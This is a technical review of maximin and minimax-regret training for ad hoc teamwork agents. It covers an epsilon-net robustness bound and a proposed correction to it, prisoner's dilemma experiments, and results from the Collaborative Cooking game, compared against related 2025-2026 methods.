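With a short list of scenarios, the table can include a column for every scenario from the start. Suppose the left-right designer starts with only "always left". Nature sends right-goers, so the best reply is "always right". The table with both policies gives the exact solution, a mixture that goes left a third of the time. The best reply to nature's new distribution earns 1/3, the same as the mixture, so the method stops.

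At each stage the designer gets a lower and an upper bound on the value. The mixture guarantees the value of the current table, and no policy can guarantee more than the best reply earns against nature's current distribution. In the example, the bounds are 0 and 0.5 at first, then both 1/3. Gradient descent-ascent doesn't produce these bounds by itself, though a designer could get the upper one by training a best reply to the final distribution.

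Lanctot et al. (2017) extended the method to large games with policy-space response oracles. They train each new policy by reinforcement learning and estimate the entries in the table from simulated play. This makes the upper bound no longer certain, because a poorly trained reply can make it look as if no improvement is possible.

Randomising between policies is easier this way, since no single network has to learn the right probabilities. If a scenario has several copies of the policy, they must all use the same randomly drawn one. The main drawback is that every row needs its own training run. Villin and colleagues allowed 40 million steps for one policy in the kitchen game, so ten rows would take 400 million. The designer can reduce this somewhat by starting each new policy from an earlier one, but a policy that starts too close to an old one may learn the same behaviour and add nothing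 to the table.

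## Whether worst-case training helps with unseen partners

A maximin policy guarantees a minimum score with any mix of the partners on the designer's list, but an ad hoc agent must work with partners who aren't on it. Theory extends the guarantee to partners who behave almost like a listed one. This extension is too weak to predict anything about the experiments so far, so the case for worst-case training depends on measured results, most of them from a single cooking game.

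### Partners close to the list

Villin and colleagues measure how different two scenarios are by comparing the background players' action probabilities. If background player $i$ follows $\pi_i$ in scenario $\sigma$ and $\pi'_i$ in scenario $\sigma'$, the distance is

$$d(\sigma, \sigma') = \max_{h} \sum_i \sum_a \big| \pi_i(a \mid h_i) - \pi'_i(a \mid h_i) \big|,$$

with the players paired up in the order that makes this number smallest. Only scenarios with the same number of focal copies have a distance. (The published definition takes the maximum over states, but partners with memory require a maximum over histories.) In the left-right game, a partner who goes left 90% of the time is at distance 0.2 from one who always goes left, because the probabilities of both actions differ by 0.1.

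A finite list of scenarios is an *ε-net* for a larger set if every scenario in the larger set is at a distance of less than $\varepsilon$ from some scenario on the list. The designer then needs to know how much a policy's utility can change between two scenarios that close together. Write $\lVert\rho\rVert$ for the largest absolute reward at any step, and $\Delta_k$ for the largest possible difference in expected reward over the last $k$ steps. The difference has three sources:

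1. The partners' next actions have slightly different probabilities, which changes the expected reward at this step by at most $\varepsilon \lVert\rho\rVert$.
2. The probabilities of the next state also change, by a total of at most $\varepsilon$. The remaining $k-1$ steps are worth at most $(k-1)\lVert\rho\rVert$, so this adds at most $\varepsilon (k-1) \lVert\rho\rVert$.
3. Even if the next state is the same, the partners can differ again later, which adds at most $\Delta_{k-1}$.

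Together these give $\Delta_k \le k\,\varepsilon\lVert\rho\rVert + \Delta_{k-1}$, and adding up all $T$ steps gives

$$|U(\pi, \sigma) - U(\pi, \sigma')| \le \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)\, \lVert\rho\rVert}{2}.$$

Villin and colleagues state a slightly smaller bound, $\varepsilon T^2 \lVert\rho\rVert / 2$. Their proof by induction uses a formula that equals zero at the last step, although they have just derived a difference of up to $\varepsilon\lVert\rho\rVert$ there.

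A one-step game shows that the error matters. Suppose an agent always goes left and gets 1 if its partner does the same and −1 otherwise. It earns 0 on average with a partner who goes left half the time and 0.2 with one who goes left 60% of the time. The distance between these partners is 0.2, so the published bound allows the agent's average earnings to differ by only about 0.1. The corrected bound allows them to differ by 0.2, as they do here.

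The published bound does hold when no reward is negative, as in both of their experiments. A partner at a distance of less than $\varepsilon$ can copy the listed partner's choice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$ at each step. The two have therefore behaved identically up to step $t$ with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$, and the utilities differ by at most

$$\lVert\rho\rVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ 1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)^t \Big] \le \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)\, \lVert\rho\rVert}{4}.$$

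The last expression is never larger than the published bound.

The bound also gives a guarantee for unseen partners. Even the new scenario in which the agent does worst is close to some listed scenario, where the agent earns at least its guaranteed minimum. Its score in the new scenario therefore falls below that minimum by no more than the bound. This holds for any policy, and the maximin policy has an advantage only because its minimum is the highest. For regret, the bound doubles because a change of partner can affect both the agent's score and the best achievable score.

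The guarantee on average utility is no stronger than the worst-case guarantee, because the new partners could all resemble the worst one on the list. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* had already made a similar argument about human partners in 2021. If the training pool contains a partner close enough to a particular person, the agent's performance with the pool gives a lower bound on its performance with that person.

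### What the bound is worth

In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, the test partners were within $\varepsilon = 0.5$ of the training partners, and the largest reward was 5. The published bound therefore allows a loss of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3^2 \times 5}{2} = 11.25$$

from a guarantee of 3. The corrected general bound allows 15, and the tighter one for non-negative rewards allows 6.33. Since no policy can score below 0 in this game, none of them guarantees anything.

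Yet the maximin policy's worst utility stayed at 3.00 on the test partners. To guarantee a utility of 3, a policy has to defect until its partner first cooperates, and it collects 5 in that round. It therefore earns at least 3 with every possible partner, however different from those in training. The constant defector is the harshest partner this game allows, and a designer who puts such a partner on the list doesn't need an ε-net for utility.

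Distance from the listed partners can also overstate the risk from an unseen partner. In the left-right game, a partner who tosses a fair coin is at distance 1 from both always-left and always-right, but the maximin agent still earns exactly 1/3 with it. The coin-tosser behaves like an even mixture of the two listed partners, and the original guarantee covers mixtures. Only a partner who does something no mixture of listed partners would do can bring the agent's return below the guarantee.

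Covering every possible partner with an ε-net is rarely practical. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, a partner has 21 possible histories, and with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ a net needs three cooperation probabilities for each. The net would therefore contain $3^{21}$ partners, or about 10 billion, and the resulting bound would still be useless.

*A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, an anonymous version of the paper submitted to a 2024 workshop, used a different test in the same game. The agent trained with only four partners: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, tit-for-tat, and one that cooperates until the agent defects. The 32 test partners were random policies that did not have to resemble the training partners.

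| Method | Average utility, test | Worst utility, training | Worst utility, test | Worst regret, training | Worst regret, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 8.65 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Minimax regret | 7.54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.11 | 8.45 |
| Population best response | 7.74 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 3.00 | 10.46 |
| Random | 8.00 | 1.50 | 2.52 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The minimax-regret policy's worst regret quadrupled, and choosing at random gave a lower worst regret than every trained policy. Low regret in training was a poor guide to regret with unfamiliar partners. In the later test, where partners were close to the training pool, the worst regret of the policy trained on the same criterion rose only slightly. The maximin policy's high average is partly due to how the test was set up. With a partner who tosses a coin, defecting earns 3 per round and cooperating earns 2, so a policy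 that mostly defects is bound to do well among random partners.

### The cooking experiment

In the Collaborative Cooking game from Melting Pot, two cooks on a small grid collect tomatoes, cook them, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. Each cook sees an image of only its immediate surroundings and has to avoid blocking the other. Villin and colleagues used two kitchens, Circuit and Cramped.

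They gave the background partners different preferences by changing their rewards during training. Partner $i$ learned from

$$\rho_{\text{social}} = \lambda_i \rho_i + (1-\lambda_i) \sum_j \rho_j,$$

where the sum includes the partner's own reward. A partner therefore always counts its own reward in full and its teammate's with weight $1-\lambda_i$. They drew $\lambda_i$ uniformly between −0.2 and 1.2, so this weight ranges from 1.2, for a partner who cares slightly more about its teammate than about itself, to −0.2, for one who mildly dislikes its teammate's success. They then multiplied any negative result by a risk-aversion factor between 0.1 and 2.

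To encourage different habits, they also gave the 20 points only to the cook who delivered the soup, and gave 1 point for putting a tomato in the pot. Because none of these rewards is negative, the risk-aversion factor can affect only partners with $\lambda_i$ above 1, about one in seven, and it probably added little variety.

The partners learned in separate groups of two, three or five, so that each group could develop its own conventions. One population of ten partners was used for training, and a second population of ten, which differed only in its random seed, was used for testing.

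Every method trained with the same partners for up to 40 million steps of PPO, with three runs each. The policies were recurrent neural networks, so they could adapt to a partner within an episode. Villin and colleagues also tested the policies on Melting Pot's own cooking scenarios, and quoted published scores there for three earlier agents (ACB, OPRE and V-MPO). Those agents had trained for a billion steps, but without these partners and not in exactly the same setting.

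The first table gives utilities, combined over the two kitchens.

| Method | Average, training | Worst, training | Average, test | Worst, test | Average, Melting Pot | Worst, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Population best response | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
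| Fictitious play | 129.9 | 0.2 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |
| Random | 42.8 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 0.0 |
| ACB | – | – | – | – | 82.4 | 0.0 |
| OPRE | – | – | – | – | 102.3 | 14.6 |
| V-MPO | – | – | – | – | 78.6 | 36.1 |

The second gives the worst regret in each set, where lower is better.

| Method | Training | Test | Melting Pot |
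|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.0 | 266.4 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 230.7 | 248.2 | 187.1 |
| Population best response | 357.6 | 327.1 | 228.1 |
| Fictitious play | 483.5 | 369.7 | 294.8 |
| Self-play | 460.8 | 367.5 | 293.4 |
| Random | 505.4 | 445.0 | 307.3 |
| ACB | – | – | 307.3 |
| OPRE | – | – | 292.7 |
| V-MPO | – | – | 306.7 |

The maximin agent delivered a little over three soups per episode with its worst test partner, compared with fewer than two for the population best response. The maximin agent had the highest average on every set. On the Melting Pot scenarios, its worst utility was more than twice that of the population best response and six times that of the best earlier agent.

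Still, its worst utility fell from 225.3 with the training partners to 66.0 with the test partners, although both populations were generated the same way. The ε-net bound gives no useful limit on such a fall. Even in a 100-step episode, the published bound would allow a loss of $100{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so it would guarantee some of the 225.3 only if every new partner were within about 0.002 of a training partner.

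### Protection or easier learning

The population best response is meant to maximise the average score over the training scenarios, but it averaged 209.7 and the maximin agent averaged 266.9. Its average was therefore at least 57 points below the best possible.

The two agents therefore differ in more than what they guard against, because one had learned to cook better by the time training ended. Aggarwal and How warn that a worst-case distribution ignores how likely each case is and can lead to poor typical performance. An exactly solved game could show this loss in performance, but in the kitchens the faster learning was enough to hide it.

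Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing distribution acts like a *curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks chosen to make learning easier. When the agent does badly with a partner, nature picks that partner more often, so the agent gets more practice with it. Once the agent improves, nature shifts to another partner the agent does badly with.

Under the uniform distribution, each of the 11 scenarios gets about 3.6 million of the 40 million steps, however hard it is. Villin and colleagues allowed about three times as many steps for a best response to a single scenario, so this may be too few for a difficult partner unless skills carry over from the other scenarios. Their learning curves fit this explanation. Both worst-case methods improved faster than the population best response, which in Circuit made almost no progress with at least one partner and ended with a worst utility close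 to zero.

That failure also suggests that the advantage depended heavily on the kitchen. If the combined figure of 96.8 is the average of the two kitchens' worst utilities, and the value in Circuit was near zero, the value in Cramped must have been around 190. The uniform distribution may have hurt performance seriously in one kitchen and only mildly in the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where all gradients were exact, the population best response did have the highest training average, as it should. The maximin policy's advantage in worst test utility was also smaller, at 3.00 against 2.48, compared with a factor of two in the kitchens. The games are too different to subtract one effect from the other, but the contrast supports the view that easier learning produced much of the cooking result.

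For a designer limited to 40 million training steps, the maximin agent was the better choice whatever the cause of its advantage. The cause matters if the designer can train for longer, because the population best response might catch up. It also matters if another curriculum, such as Ruhdorfer and colleagues' Unsupervised Partner Design, would do as well. A fair test would keep training the population best response until its training average at least matched the maximin agent's, then compare the two on new partners.

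Training with the hardest partners doesn't always make learning easier, as Ruhdorfer and colleagues found with generated partners. Villin and colleagues' partners had all learned to cook, so the maximin agent could usually get some reward with the partner nature chose. The curriculum effect probably depends on having a pool of partners who can already do the task.

### Few runs and familiar partners

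Some of the differences are large relative to the standard errors across the three runs, and others are not. On the test partners, maximin leads the population best response in worst utility by 32.4 points, about 3.6 times the standard error of the difference. Minimax regret leads by nearly as much, 31.5 points, but its runs varied more, so its lead is less than twice the standard error. The 0.9-point gap between the two worst-case methods is within the noise. Maximin's lead on the Melting Pot scenarios is much clearer, at about ten standard errors.

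All three runs used the same ten training partners and the same ten test partners, so the standard errors don't include the variation from sampling different partners. This variation especially affects the worst utility, which can depend on a single partner. Repeating the experiment with ten new pairs of training and test populations would be more informative than doing ten more runs with the same pair.

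The regret results have another source of error, since Villin and colleagues had to estimate the best achievable score in every scenario, including the test scenarios, by training a separate agent. Poor estimates misdirect the regret agent's training and can also distort the final scores. If the separate agent failed to find a good reply to some partner, every method's regret with that partner is underestimated, and the true worst case may be hidden. In any case, minimax regret's advantage in worst-case regret on the training and test sets is within the noise, and maximin did better on regret too on the Melting Pot scenarios.

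Much of the field shares the weakness of testing agents with partners generated by the same procedure as the training partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 partners and tests it on a separate population generated by the same procedure. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does the same with its simulated partners, though it also tests with people. Testing on such partners can detect an agent that has memorised its training partners, but it can't show how the agent would cope with someone whose habits the procedure never produces.

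The Melting Pot scenarios are better evidence on this point because another group built them. Maximin's worst utility there, 224.9, was almost the same as in training. However, those scenarios may be easier. An agent that acts at random averages 60.6 in them, nearly twice its 32.2 with the test partners, which suggests that many Melting Pot partners can deliver soups with little help.

### Earlier evidence from single agents

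Experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues with a single agent and an unknown environment help to separate two possible benefits of worst-case training, protection against bad scenarios and easier learning. In one experiment, they generated five sets of 16 random decision processes, small enough to calculate the policies instead of training them gradually. They compared the minimax-regret policy with the best policy for a uniform prior in each set, and the minimax-regret policy had significantly lower worst-case regret. A curriculum can't explain the difference, because neither policy was trained. But they scored both policies on the same 16 processes they had used to calculate them, where the minimax-regret policy has the lowest worst-case regret by definition. The experiment shows that the choice of prior can matter a lot in a typical random problem, but it doesn't test new environments.

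Their larger experiment comes closer to doing so. In it, the policy trained together with the prior was the most robust across six priors. One of the six was uniform, one was the worst prior they had found, and two were blends of those. The other two differed in kind. One was a prior over processes with deterministic transitions, and the other was a single standard test problem called Chain.

The result fits both explanations, because training the policy and the prior together gives the policy some protection against a change of prior and also more varied practice than a fixed prior would.

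### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the cooking experiment by October 2026, so the recent evidence is indirect. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) cites Villin and colleagues among work on modelling partners, although their method doesn't model partners. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tests two-agent and three-agent teams in Overcooked. The baselines it lists include self-play, fictitious co-play, the maximum entropy population and GAMMA, which trains with a wide range of possible partners, but not maximin training over a fixed pool.

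Several methods give difficult partners more weight without solving the full game. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training* ranks partners by difficulty to set how often the agent trains with each one. In the extreme case, where the agent always trains with the hardest partner, this would optimise its worst performance over the population, according to the paper. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) varies the kitchen together with the partner. For each partner it stores the kitchens where the agent earned least, and it favours the partner with the lowest of these returns. An earlier method for two-player zero-sum games used the highest regret instead. The 2025 method uses low returns because cooperating players share their reward, so raising the lowest return raises the minimum the team can expect. This objective is close to maximin utility, but the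 method pursues it through a deliberate curriculum.

Such methods usually change the partners as well as their weights, so it is hard to tell which change helped. In Ruhdorfer and colleagues' comparison, the maximum entropy method beat fictitious co-play, but the two methods used different training pools. Wang and colleagues' results for ROTATE are hard to interpret for the same reason. Villin and colleagues' experiment is unusually free of this problem because every method had access to the same ten partners.

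The choice of partners in the training pool may matter more than their weights, because maximin training can only redistribute practice among the partners it has. If none of them blocks the agent's usual route, no distribution over the pool will teach the agent to go around. In *PopGen* (2026), agents that trained with larger generated populations earned more with their worst unfamiliar partner in Overcooked. Agents from self-play and fictitious co-play earned nothing with theirs, both in Overcooked and in a second game. The larger populations were also more diverse, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or diversity was responsible. Hedayatian and colleagues found that diversity predicted performance with new partners poorly, but that doesn't settle whether it improves performance with the worst one.

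Some evidence also supports caution in general. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested risk-averse agents in a stag hunt and in Overcooked by making the partner repeat one fixed action with probability $\delta$ and otherwise play normally. This partner is within a distance of $2\delta$ of the original, so the experiment directly tests small departures from a known partner. The paper reports that the risk-averse agents also did better with unseen partners in Overcooked than the agents they were compared with, and takes this as a sign that they adapt to changes in a partner's behaviour. However, these agents are cautious about what a given partner might do, not about which partner will appear.

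In one layout tested in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), Forced Coordination, however, a population best response did better than both GAMMA and the paper's own method, TALENTS, which train with a wider range of partners. The paper's explanation is that many of these partners were unskilled or uncooperative, so the agents earned too little reward to learn the task well. Neither GAMMA nor TALENTS solves a maximin game, but a nature that minimises utility would favour such partners if they were in the pool, and under a fixed training budget the agent might end up worse with all partners.
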